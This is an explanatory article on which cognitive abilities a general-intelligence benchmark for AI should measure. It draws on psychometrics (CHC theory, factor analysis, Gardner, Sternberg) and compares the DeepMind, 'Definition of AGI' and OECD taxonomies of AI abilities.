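# Which cognitive abilities a general intelligence benchmark should measure

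## What does a general intelligence benchmark need a list of abilities for?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Most benchmarks cover one kind of work. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a system earns a point for each answer that exactly matches the correct one. A general intelligence benchmark should instead measure how close a system comes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about which tasks and which people that definition refers to, so they also disagree about what the benchmark should measure.

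Nobody can write down every task that people can do, so a general intelligence benchmark has to sample them, and its designers need a list of abilities to decide what to include. If the list names language, mathematics and spatial reasoning, they can see that a suite of essay questions and algebra leaves out spatial reasoning. The list also helps readers interpret the result. They rarely care about the few hundred items in the test and want to know how the system will do on other tasks of the same kind. They can only judge that if somebody has sorted tasks into kinds. Separate scores for separate abilities also help locate the weakness when a system fails, which is why *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls for tasks that isolate one ability at a time.

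All of this assumes that a score on a task reveals an ability. Sometimes it reveals something else.

### What a digit-span score measures

In the digit-span *task*, an examiner reads out digits, one per second, and the person repeats them in order. Chase and Ericsson (1982, *Skill and Working Memory*) made the next sequence one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. The *score* is the number of digits the person can repeat, about seven for most adults.

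A score of seven describes how one person did with one kind of material on one afternoon. If we say that the person has the *ability* to hold short lists in mind, we predict that they would also cope with letters or a shopping list. A *construct* goes a step further, to a property that nobody can observe directly and that psychologists infer from test performance. The construct here is working memory, the limited store in which people keep information available while they think.

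Things other than working memory can raise a digit-span score. An examiner whose voice rises and falls may help the listener group the digits, so the test instructions in *Eight brain structures mediate the age-related alterations of the working memory* call for a constant pitch. Practice can raise the score much more. Chase and Ericsson trained one man, S.F., for 264 sessions over two years, and his span rose from 7 digits to a best of 82. S.F., a long-distance runner, had learned to recode the digits as running times. *Can short-term memory be trained?* (Norris, Hall and Gathercole, 2019) reports that his span for letters stayed at 7 throughout, so his underlying capacity apparently had not grown. It is also uncertain what the test measures in people who use no such strategies. In *Memory span as a measure of individual differences in memory capacity*, digit span had no significant relation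 to performance on other short-term memory tasks, but it did track how well people remembered the order of events.

The score is an even poorer measure of the construct for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave the task to 50 people and nine models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The people averaged 6.88 digits, and every model was perfect on lists of up to twenty. A model can attend to any earlier part of its text while it writes the answer, so the task is closer to copying from a sheet of paper. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer only from a store with room for four short notes, the scores came much closer to the human ones.

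Results differ again when the digits must be recalled in reverse, which many psychologists consider the better test of working memory proper. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) found that six openly available models recalled 50 digits almost perfectly in order, but most of the six managed only 11 to 20 in reverse. People drop from about seven digits to five, a loss of about 30 percent, while the models lost more than half. However, de Langis and colleagues call memory comparisons with people "inherently flawed".

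The same percentile can mean different things for a person and a model. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave ten models parts of a standard adult intelligence test. Most of them scored at or above the 99.5th percentile on its working memory index, which includes digit span. The score is correct, and a psychologist who saw it in a person would expect that person to do well on many other tasks that strain working memory. But a model has the list of digits in its input, so its digit span result alone gives no reason to expect the same.

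### Construct validity, ecological validity and ontologies

A language model's digit-span score lacks *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the term to a 1955 psychology paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Digit span also has low *ecological validity*, the degree to which the tasks in a test resemble real tasks that people value, because people rarely need a list of digits recited back to them.

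A test can have one kind of validity and lack the other. Fixing a bug in a real program has high ecological validity because people pay for that work. But it requires reading, planning, memory and knowledge of the programming language all at once, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a failure. The designer of a general intelligence benchmark wants both kinds of validity and will often have to trade one for the other.

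Many existing benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure or evidence that they measure it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

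A benchmark's label also doesn't reliably show what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. BBQ-accuracy is labelled a bias test, but it ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks. A developer who reports it as evidence of low bias may in large part be reporting that the model reasons well.

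It helps, then, to separate the list of abilities from the tests, since either can be good when the other is bad. An *ontology* describes what a benchmark should measure, including the categories and how they relate, but not the test items. An ontology of memory would specify whether forward and backward digit span belong in one category or two. The benchmark would supply the lists of digits, the time limits and the scoring rule.

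### The levels and principles of "Levels of AGI"

*Position: Levels of AGI* (2024), a position paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, shaped how researchers now ask which abilities belong on the list. The group first released it in 2023 and last revised it in September 2025. The paper offers an ontology and leaves the benchmark itself to a wider group of researchers.

Morris and colleagues start from nine existing definitions and tests of AGI or something close to it, which would have a tester measure very different things. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, including cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, would give the system $100,000 and see whether it could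 make $1 million. Morris and colleagues see merit in each of these, but they object that a focus on economic value may miss artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. They add that a system that fails some of Marcus's tasks may not be an AGI, but it is unclear whether passing all five would be enough.

They draw six principles from the nine definitions that any definition should meet. The most important one for a list of abilities is to focus on what a system can do, not on the process behind it. A system need not think or understand as people do, and it need not be conscious. Under this principle, a model that recites fifty digits in a digit span test gets full credit, whether or not it has anything like a human memory store. The entries on the list therefore have to name ranges of tasks, and "working memory", in the sense of a limited store, would be an awkward entry. Construct validity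 still matters, because "good at mathematics" is a claim about more than the problems in the test, with or without a theory of how the system solves them.

Another principle shortens the list by leaving out physical skills. Morris and colleagues require AGI to perform cognitive tasks, by which they mean non-physical ones. In their view, physical skills would make a system more general but are not a prerequisite for AGI. They concede that a system might need a body to acquire some of the world knowledge that cognitive tasks demand. Even then, a benchmark would not test for one. Morris and colleagues do treat metacognitive tasks, such as learning new tasks or knowing when to ask a human for help, as prerequisites.

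The remaining four principles concern how one measures:

- Generality and performance both count. A system that can attempt everything and gets much of it wrong does not qualify.
- Potential is enough. A system that could do a job counts as able to do it, even if law or custom keeps it out of the workplace.
- Tasks should have ecological validity, with "value" including social and artistic value as well as money, even if this means giving up metrics that are easy to automate.
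- The definition should mark stages on the path to AGI and not a single finishing line, much as the car industry has levels of driving automation.

The two dimensions are *performance* and *generality*. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Performance is divided into ascending levels.

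| Level | Performance required | Narrow system at this level | General system at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | human workers coordinated by computer |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and other chatbots of 2023 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | smart speakers | none |
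| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | spelling and grammar checkers | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | the chess computer Deep Blue | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none |

The examples come from the paper itself. Its assessment of chatbots dates from September 2023 and was not updated in the 2025 revision, so it is no guide to current systems. The revision did rename Level 4, previously called "Virtuoso".

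From Level 2 upwards, the table compares a system with "skilled adults", meaning adults who have the skill a task requires. A system's English prose is therefore compared only with that of literate, fluent English speakers. The 2026 follow-up framework by Burnell and colleagues, which shares three authors with the original, instead uses a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice of comparison group can change a result considerably. Most adults cannot program, so a system that writes mediocre code would rank high in a representative sample but below the median among programmers.

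### The provisional list and what it leaves open

Morris and colleagues describe generality with a list of abilities rather than a scale. They propose that a benchmark cover linguistic intelligence, mathematical and logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, interpersonal and intrapersonal social intelligence (roughly, understanding other people and understanding oneself), the ability to learn new skills, and creativity. They offer these as examples, with the words "including (but not limited to)", and do not derive them from data. They say a benchmark might also include tests based on psychological theories of intelligence (the Cattell-Horn-Carroll, or CHC, theory is one), but only after someone has checked that such tests are valid for computers.

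They then single out metacognition, which they take to include learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and theory of mind, which is reasoning about what others believe, want, intend or feel. This is broader than the usual meaning, a system's knowledge and control of its own cognitive processes. A general system has to learn new skills because no developer can prepare it for every possible use. To know when to ask for help, it has to predict how well it will do, and people who rely on it need that prediction to be right. A system that lacks theory of mind will have trouble doing what its users want.

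The list would not work as a taxonomy. Learning new skills appears both as its own entry and under metacognition, and theory of mind could sit under metacognition or social intelligence, as the authors acknowledge. The list also omits memory, attention and perception, all of which Burnell and colleagues later included. These flaws are not serious in a list of examples, but they become serious when someone wants to compute a result from it, because the authors leave open which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some are always required.

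The same system can get different ratings depending on which tasks a benchmark includes and how it counts them. Suppose a benchmark tests ten abilities with one task each. A system reaches the 95th percentile of skilled adults on nine but does no better than an unskilled person at learning new skills. If a system must pass 90 percent of the tasks, this one is an Expert AGI. If it must pass all of them, it is an Emerging AGI, two levels lower. Now suppose the designers think learning is important and give it three tasks instead of one, and the system fails all three. It has then passed nine of twelve tasks, or 75 percent, and loses its Expert rating even under the 90 percent rule.

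Morris and colleagues give a 90 percent rule as an example but do not adopt it. They expect the right figure to be very high but below 100, reasonably arguing that individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. Elsewhere they define a Competent AGI by its performance on "most" cognitive tasks, which in ordinary English could mean 51 percent.

Testers could always add more tasks to a benchmark. They can show that a system is not an AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, but showing that it is one requires a benchmark that keeps growing. If a system passes the great majority of the tasks, including new ones that testers add, Morris and colleagues would grant it the level for practical purposes and treat any undiscovered failures as too exotic to matter. How reassuring that is depends on where the testers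 looked, and so on the list of abilities they started from.

"Levels of AGI" only partly settles whether some tasks should be compulsory. It calls metacognitive capabilities "key prerequisites" for generality in its principles, which suggests that a system lacking them could not compensate with strength in mathematics. But its discussion of testing leaves open whether a system must always pass metacognitive tasks.

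## Where do lists of human abilities come from, and how well are they supported?

The list in "Levels of AGI" resembles that of the American psychologist Howard Gardner. Its linguistic, mathematical, spatial, interpersonal and intrapersonal entries correspond to five of his eight "intelligences". "Levels of AGI" also mentions CHC theory, which psychologists developed by giving people large numbers of tests and analysing the correlations. Gardner instead weighed evidence from many fields and used his judgement. The results differ on basic matters such as memory, which is a major heading in CHC theory but not one of Gardner's intelligences.

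### From correlations to factors

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one ability test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* ranks it among the most replicated findings in psychology. Spearman attributed it to a single general factor, *g*. In the 1930s the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued for seven separate primary abilities instead. Both used factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many test scores with a few underlying variables.

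Suppose many people take two verbal tests (vocabulary and reading) and two spatial tests (mental rotation and map reading). The tests within each pair correlate at 0.6, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

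| Component | Vocabulary | Reading | Rotation | Maps | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | 2.2 | 55% |
| 2 | + | + | − | − | 1.0 | 25% |
| 3 | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0.4 | 10% |

An eigenvalue is the amount of variation a component captures, in units of one test's variation. Here it equals the sum of vocabulary's correlations with all four tests (1 with itself, then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3), each given the component's sign for that test. Component 1 captures 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.2 of the total of 4, or 55 percent. Component 2 captures 1 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.0, or 25 percent.

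Component 1 weights all four tests equally, so a person's score on it is in effect their average. It is large because people who score above average on one test tend to score above average on the others. Component 2 is the difference between verbal and spatial scores. It doesn't measure either ability on its own, since someone who does badly on all four tests but slightly less badly on the verbal ones still gets a positive score. The other two components only reflect differences between tests of the same kind.

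Any set of tests that all correlate positively has a first component like this one, so finding it adds only a measure of the pattern's strength to Spearman's observation. The rest of the result depends on which tests are included. With the verbal pair alone, one component would capture 80 percent of the variance, and the analysis would not show that verbal and spatial skill can differ. In real batteries, though, the general factor is fairly stable. Johnson (2004) recounts that Robert Thorndike inserted 17 tests into each of six batteries and compared how strongly they related to the general factor each time. The six sets of results correlated with one another at a median of 0.83.

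Components combine the variance that tests share with the variance specific to each test, including luck on the day. Factor analysis proper models only the shared variance, and can do so in more than one way. In one model of the example, a general factor accounts for 30 percent of each test's variance, a verbal or spatial factor for another 30 percent, and sources specific to the test for the remaining 40 percent. Another model has no general factor, only a verbal and a spatial factor that correlate at 0.5 and each account for 60 percent of the variance in their own tests. Both models reproduce the correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 exactly, so we cannot use these data to choose between them.

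### Carroll's three levels and CHC theory

The psychologists CHC theory is named after also disagreed about this choice. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized knowledge, which they have acquired. His student John Horn added more broad abilities. In 1993 John Carroll reanalyzed more than 460 datasets and arranged the results in three levels. *Giftedness*, a 2026 review, counts over 70 narrow abilities at his bottom level, eight broad ones in the middle and *g* at the top.

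The broad abilities matter most to anyone drawing up a list. Here are seven of them, with the kind of task that the Woodcock-Johnson tests, an American battery, use for each:

| Broad ability | Typical task |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | work out an unfamiliar rule from examples |
| Comprehension-knowledge | explain words, answer general-knowledge questions |
| Visual processing | recognise a pattern of blocks after rotation |
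| Auditory processing | blend separate speech sounds into a word |
| Working memory | hear objects and numbers mixed together and repeat them in sorted order |
| Retrieval fluency | name as many things of one kind as possible in a minute |
| Processing speed | find matching letter patterns against the clock |

Horn agreed with Carroll on most of the middle level but rejected the top one, *g*, which he regarded as a statistical abstraction. Carroll suspected that *g* had a biological basis but conceded that it might be a "mathematical artifact". *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) dates the joint label, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, to 1999, when Richard Woodcock wanted a common name for the theory behind two overlapping test projects. Both Horn and Carroll came to dislike the label because it implied that they agreed. McGrew, who helped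 to build the theory and the Woodcock-Johnson tests, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

The number of broad abilities is also unsettled. One later version has 16. A version in *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* has 17, three of them unconfirmed, and some specialists would include up to 20. Attention is not one of the broad abilities, but *How do we measure attention* points out that it appears under fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed. A designer who uses CHC, as some designers of AI taxonomies do, still has to specify which version and which abilities.

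### Do the broad abilities hold up?

Gary Canivez, Eric Youngstrom and other critics accept that psychologists can measure the general factor and that it predicts important outcomes, but they doubt that scores for the broad abilities add much. According to *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023), these critics think that what remains of a broad ability after subtracting the general factor is too small and too unreliable to interpret in an individual.

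The four-test example illustrates the objection if the correlation between verbal and spatial tests rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while the correlation within each pair stays at 0.6. The general factor then accounts for 50 percent of the variance in each test, and the verbal or spatial factor for only 10 percent. If a psychologist adds each child's two verbal scores, the general factor accounts for about 62 percent of the variance in the totals and the verbal factor for about 12 percent. A low verbal total would then mostly be a sign of low scores across all four tests.

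McGrew and colleagues reply that the critics' preferred model, in which *g* acts on every test directly, assigns variance to *g* first and only what remains to the broad abilities. Other researchers, using models in which *g* acts on tests through the broad abilities, have found that some broad abilities predict performance in particular school subjects beyond what *g* predicts. McGrew and colleagues then analyzed 20 Woodcock-Johnson tests without a general factor, using data from about 3,260 people aged 9 to 19. They linked two tests if their scores still correlated after controlling for the other 18. The tests fell into seven groups, which match the seven abilities in the table above.

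This is weaker support than it sounds, because McGrew and colleagues had picked the 20 tests as good markers of CHC abilities, and the working memory tests no longer grouped together when they added three mathematics measures. By controlling for all the other tests, they also removed most of what the tests have in common. They can show that the remainder is orderly, but the critics object that it is small. Its size seems to be the right thing to measure when interpreting one child's scores. A benchmark designer, however, needs to know whether tasks fall into kinds, and an orderly remainder is some evidence that they do.

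Another criticism is that the argument is circular, because the people who designed the Woodcock-Johnson tests to fit the theory then cited the results as evidence for it. McGrew accepts this criticism for the early years but considers it moot today. The best evidence on his side is *Beyond individual intelligence tests* (Caemmerer, Keith and Reynolds, 2020), which combined data on nearly 4,000 young people from six intelligence tests by different authors. All but one of the 66 subtests belonged to the broad ability that CHC theory assigns them. Some of the circularity remains, because CHC theory has guided the design of most major intelligence tests since the 1990s, but the six included a Wechsler test from 1991, which predates the name "CHC".

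Caemmerer and colleagues also could not statistically distinguish fluid reasoning from the general factor, *g*. If they are the same thing, a list of ten abilities that includes "reasoning" puts the general factor alongside its own parts. But in McGrew's analysis of 46 Woodcock-Johnson tests taken by 1,618 teenagers, fluid reasoning was no closer to *g* than several other abilities were, and acquired knowledge was closer to *g* than fluid reasoning was. The studies used different tests and samples, and whether fluid reasoning is the same thing as *g* is still an open question.

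### Gardner's intelligences and Sternberg's three abilities

Gardner thought that this whole tradition had started from too narrow a set of tests. He wanted a theory that covered musicians, athletes and politicians as well as good students. Davis, Christodoulou and Seider (2011), in *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a chapter they wrote with Gardner, set out eight criteria for an intelligence:

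- It can be unusually strong or weak on its own, as in prodigies, savants or people with brain damage.
- It has a distinct basis in the brain.
- It develops along its own path.
- It has roots in evolution.
- People can express it in a symbol system, such as writing or musical notation.
- Evidence from psychometric tests supports it.
- Experimental tasks can distinguish it from other intelligences.
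- It has a core set of mental operations.

Gardner's original list consisted of linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligence. In the 1990s he added naturalistic intelligence, the ability to tell apart plants, animals and the like. He has rejected many other candidates. Humour, in his view, combines logical and interpersonal intelligence. He excludes attention because an intelligence has to work on a particular kind of content, and people can attend to any kind. He divides memory among the intelligences rather than counting it separately, because brain-damaged patients can lose memory for language and keep memory for music.

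The criteria are sensible, but applying them takes judgment, because a candidate has to meet them "sufficiently" and there is no fixed pass mark. The philosopher John White objected that a psychologist with a different background would have picked different criteria and ended up with different intelligences. Davis and colleagues defend the process as systematic but concede "a certain degree of subjectivity".

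They also propose testing whether skills within one intelligence correlate more highly with each other than with skills in another. In *Beyond g*, a thesis that led to a 2006 article with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon, Visser gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate test of general ability. Visser found positive correlations across the intelligences and a large general factor, whereas Gardner's theory seems to predict low correlations. Every purely cognitive test correlated significantly with general ability, and a naturalistic classification task was among those most strongly related to the general factor. The musical and bodily tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not correlate significantly with general ability.

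Gardner does not deny that such correlations exist, but he and his co-authors argue that *g* may only reflect what short, artificial tests have in common, such as speed, the ability to follow instructions or motivation to do well. In *Addressing Critics of MI Theory*, Gardner rejects the idea that a short test can measure intellect. This is a fair concern about any test battery, and Visser partly addressed it by including nonverbal measures in most domains. But Gardner offers no better instrument. Davis and colleagues say that no test directly assesses his intelligences, and that we have to infer spatial intelligence, for example, from excellence in architecture or sculpture. A benchmark designer can still use his list as a reminder of what school-like tests omit, but the evidence does not support treating its entries as independent.

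Robert Sternberg, another American psychologist, divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical abilities. Conventional tests contain analytical problems. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Theories of Multiple Intelligences* gives captioning an untitled cartoon as an example of a creative task. Sternberg's team developed such measures with support from the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test in the United States. For these to be three separate abilities, creative tasks would have to correlate more with one another than with analytical tasks, and the same would have to be true of practical tasks. Showing that the new measures predict differences in college grades that the SAT misses is not enough, because captioning a cartoon also draws on vocabulary, effort and a sense of humour. Sternberg's division is more useful as a warning that a benchmark full of well-defined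 problems with one right answer would miss a lot than as a list of abilities.

### When one ability fails and another survives

Gardner's first criterion uses evidence from brain damage, which does not depend on correlations among healthy people. Henry Molaison, known as H.M., had surgery for epilepsy in 1953 and afterwards formed almost no lasting memories of new events, but he could still repeat a short list of digits. After a head injury, another patient, K.F., could reliably repeat only one or two digits but had normal long-term memory.

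Both patients are needed to show that the two abilities are separate. With H.M. alone, one could argue that remembering events is harder than repeating digits, so damage to a single memory system would affect it first. K.F.'s opposite pattern rules that out. Experiments on healthy people can separate abilities in a similar way. For example, repeating a word aloud while memorising impairs memory for a list of words more than memory for positions on a screen. Partly because of such experiments, psychologists describe working memory as several stores for particular kinds of content plus a general capacity to control attention, as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains.

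Two abilities can depend on different brain systems and still correlate across people, for example because good health and schooling help both, so none of this contradicts the positive manifold. If two tests did not correlate, Carroll took that as a sign that they involved different processes, but he was much more reluctant to infer a shared process from a high correlation. Evidence from brain damage can justify almost any number of distinctions. Davis and colleagues expect that musical intelligence would split into rhythm, melody, harmony and timbre, and a list at that level of detail would be unwieldy. Studies of patients can show that two abilities are distinct, but a benchmark designer still has to decide which distinctions to include in the list.

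### Three explanations of the general factor

Spearman thought that the tests correlate because they all draw on the same kind of mental energy. Later psychologists suggested mental speed instead. Either would explain the correlations, but nobody has identified a mechanism in the brain that produces them.

The theory of *dynamic mutualism* explains correlations between abilities without a common cause. In this theory, abilities start out separate and strengthen each other as a child grows. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow explanations, and better reasoning makes it easier to guess what new words mean. Even weak effects are enough to produce a correlation. Suppose two abilities have unrelated starting levels, and each ends up at its own starting level plus a fifth of the other's final level. Across many people, their final levels will correlate at about 0.38.

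Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway propose *process overlap theory*, in which each test requires many mental processes and two tests correlate because they share some of them. No process is necessary for every test. Such overlap could also produce the correlations in the four-test example. If 20 processes vary independently between people and each test score is the sum of ten of them, the processes can be assigned so that tests within a pair share six, tests from different pairs share three, and no process contributes to all four tests. The correlations are then 0.6 within pairs and 0.3 between them, and the first component again captures 55 percent of the variance, although it doesn't correspond to anything in these people's heads.

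Kovacs and Conway claim that the processes that control attention and working memory overlap most, because tests of every kind use them, while other processes serve only verbal or only spatial material. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* adds that strength in one verbal process can make up for weakness in another, but a weak general process limits the whole performance. Someone who loses track of the goal halfway through a puzzle will do badly however well they can rotate shapes. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) describes *g* in this theory as an index of abilities, not a psychological attribute.

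Correlations between test scores cannot show which of the three explanations is right, since all three can account for them. Training studies could help, but their results so far fit none of the three well. If attention control is a bottleneck, or if abilities strengthen one another, then training one ability should improve the others. McGrew and colleagues, who favour attention control as the central ability, concede that people mostly improve on tasks similar to those they practised. Mutualism might still fit this finding if abilities strengthen one another mainly in childhood.

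### What a factor says about a single mind

Under any of these theories, a factor summarises how people differ. McGrew and colleagues compare *g* to a car's horsepower, which depends on the fuel, ignition, cooling and other systems together. You can rank cars by horsepower, but it isn't a part of the car. McGrew and colleagues also compare a broad-ability score to a student's grade average, which summarises the grades without causing any of them.

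So we can't tell from a factor whether a person who gets better at one task will get better at another. People with a long memory span for digits tend to have a long one for letters too, but the runner S.F.'s practice with digits did not lengthen his span for letters. A factor found in people also may not appear in another population, so whether it appears among AI systems has to be tested separately.

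Human test data also can't identify abilities that don't vary between people, however much of it there is, because a factor can only emerge from tests on which people get different scores. Practically every adult knows that a cup still exists when somebody puts a book in front of it. Everyone would get full marks on a test of that knowledge, so the scores wouldn't correlate with anything and the ability wouldn't appear in CHC theory. But a machine without that knowledge would fail at many ordinary tasks.

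## Which abilities do the main AI taxonomies name, and where do they disagree?

Taxonomies of AI abilities can include abilities that CHC theory leaves out, such as object permanence, the knowledge that a hidden object still exists. The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues lists it with gravity and momentum under "intuitive physics". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) and the AI Capability Indicators of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, are meant to be similarly broad. The DeepMind framework starts from cognitive science, *A Definition of AGI* from intelligence tests, and the OECD indicators from the abilities that people use at work.

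Early definitions of AGI were short lists of abilities. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper in which Mark Gubrud described systems that could acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge. A 2007 book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin added some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was created. A tester could not have used either definition, because neither includes criteria for deciding whether a system has these abilities.

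### Ten faculties from cognitive science

Burnell and colleagues drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. They name eight basic faculties:

- Perception: taking in images, sound and text, up to understanding what a text means.
- Generation: producing text, speech and actions, including mouse clicks and a robot's movements.
- Attention: staying focused on what matters for the current goal, while still noticing unexpected changes.
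- Learning: acquiring concepts, skills and languages through experience, study or watching others.
- Memory: keeping track of facts, events and skills over time, and discarding what is out of date.
- Reasoning: drawing conclusions by deduction, induction, analogy or calculation.
- Metacognition: knowing one's own abilities and limits, and noticing and correcting one's own errors.
- Executive functions: setting goals, planning, suppressing habits and switching between tasks.

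Two "composite" faculties combine these. Problem solving includes mathematical problems, algorithms, everyday physics and scientific discovery. Social cognition includes reading facial expressions, theory of mind, cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. Burnell and colleagues say the last two could be regarded as harmful capabilities.

Like "Levels of AGI", the framework concerns what a system can do, not how it does it. Burnell and colleagues therefore don't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, which are mechanisms of the human brain that a machine may lack. They do list working memory, but under executive functions, because they define it as manipulating information for some purpose, such as rotating an image in the mind. Repeating fifty digits in order therefore doesn't show much working memory.

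The research behind the list is about people. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that an AI system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. Their reasons are plausible. For instance, a system that cannot plan should struggle with long, multi-step jobs. But they acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these links, and they present no data on whether the ten faculties are separate in AI systems.

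Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that the boundaries between faculties are blurred. Knowledge of one's own abilities could count as ordinary world knowledge, and psychologists often treat the control of attention as an executive function. Learning and memory are hard to test separately, although a system can fail at either one, by never taking in a new fact or by taking it in and later losing it. They cite Kovacs and Conway, the psychologists behind process overlap theory, to support the point that the faculties overlap and build on one another.

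Burnell and colleagues expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to AI, and they expect AI systems to develop abilities that people lack. Some systems already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Language models also receive text directly as encoded characters, whereas people read it with their eyes or fingertips. Burnell and colleagues list direct text input as a separate kind of perception and suggest that an AGI should, at a minimum, understand a text as well as a person who reads it.

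### Ten domains from intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". To make this precise, they use CHC theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. The group of 33 includes Kevin McGrew, who helped build the theory, and Gary Marcus, whose five tasks were among the definitions that Morris and colleagues reviewed. Each of their ten domains counts for a tenth of an overall "AGI Score".

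| Domain | One of the example tasks |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a text |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback |
| Working memory | put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order |
| Long-term memory storage | summarise the ending of a draft novel from the day before |
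| Long-term memory retrieval | list as many uses for a pencil as possible |
| Visual processing | find the flat pattern that does not fold into a cube |
| Auditory processing | decide whether two made-up words rhyme |
| Speed | copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds |

Seven of these correspond to the seven broad abilities that McGrew's team found in the Woodcock-Johnson tests. The other three are reading and writing, mathematics, and long-term memory storage.

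Hendrycks and colleagues cite as evidence a century of factor analysis and the fact that almost all major intelligence tests now follow CHC theory. For the theory's limitations, they refer readers to two of its critics, Canivez and Youngstrom. Even if the critics are wrong, this evidence doesn't cover the tasks Hendrycks and colleagues added to the ten domains that make sense only for machines, such as speaking in a voice that does not sound robotic. They placed voice quality under auditory processing and avoiding invented facts (hallucinations) under memory retrieval. These additions may be sensible, but factor analysis of human test scores gives little guidance on where they belong.

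Hendrycks and colleagues prefer narrow tasks because a system can often pass a broad one by using a strength to make up for a weakness. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model without lasting memory can appear to remember a project if its user pastes the whole history into every request. To catch this, they test storage by asking about yesterday's conversation or last weekend's film. They gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero out of ten for storage, while GPT-5's total score was 57 percent.

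"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that its list of abilities is not exhaustive and omits the bodily abilities in Gardner's theory. Its examples are in English and not culturally neutral. Many of its tasks also mix abilities. Following a film, for example, requires hearing, vision and working memory. The paper also acknowledges that a score of 100 percent represents someone who has mastered every area tested, not someone who merely has a college degree. The full score is therefore a higher bar than "well-educated adult" suggests, since many graduates would lose points on the calculus problems alone.

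### Nine scales from the abilities people use at work

The OECD wanted to help governments judge what AI means for jobs and schools. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* lists abilities rather than work tasks, which labour economists use, because a modern economy has thousands of distinct tasks and a single task usually demands several skills that AI may affect differently. Human abilities also change slowly, so the framework should stay usable while AI advances.

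The OECD released the indicators as a beta version in June 2025, with nine scales. Five of them cover vision, language, creativity, problem solving and social interaction. One combines metacognition with critical thinking, and another combines knowledge with learning and memory. The last two, manipulation and robotic intelligence, are for robots. Manipulation covers handling physical objects. Robotic intelligence covers moving around and acting independently in a physical environment, which draws on most of the other abilities. Each scale runs from level 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, for everything people can do in that domain.

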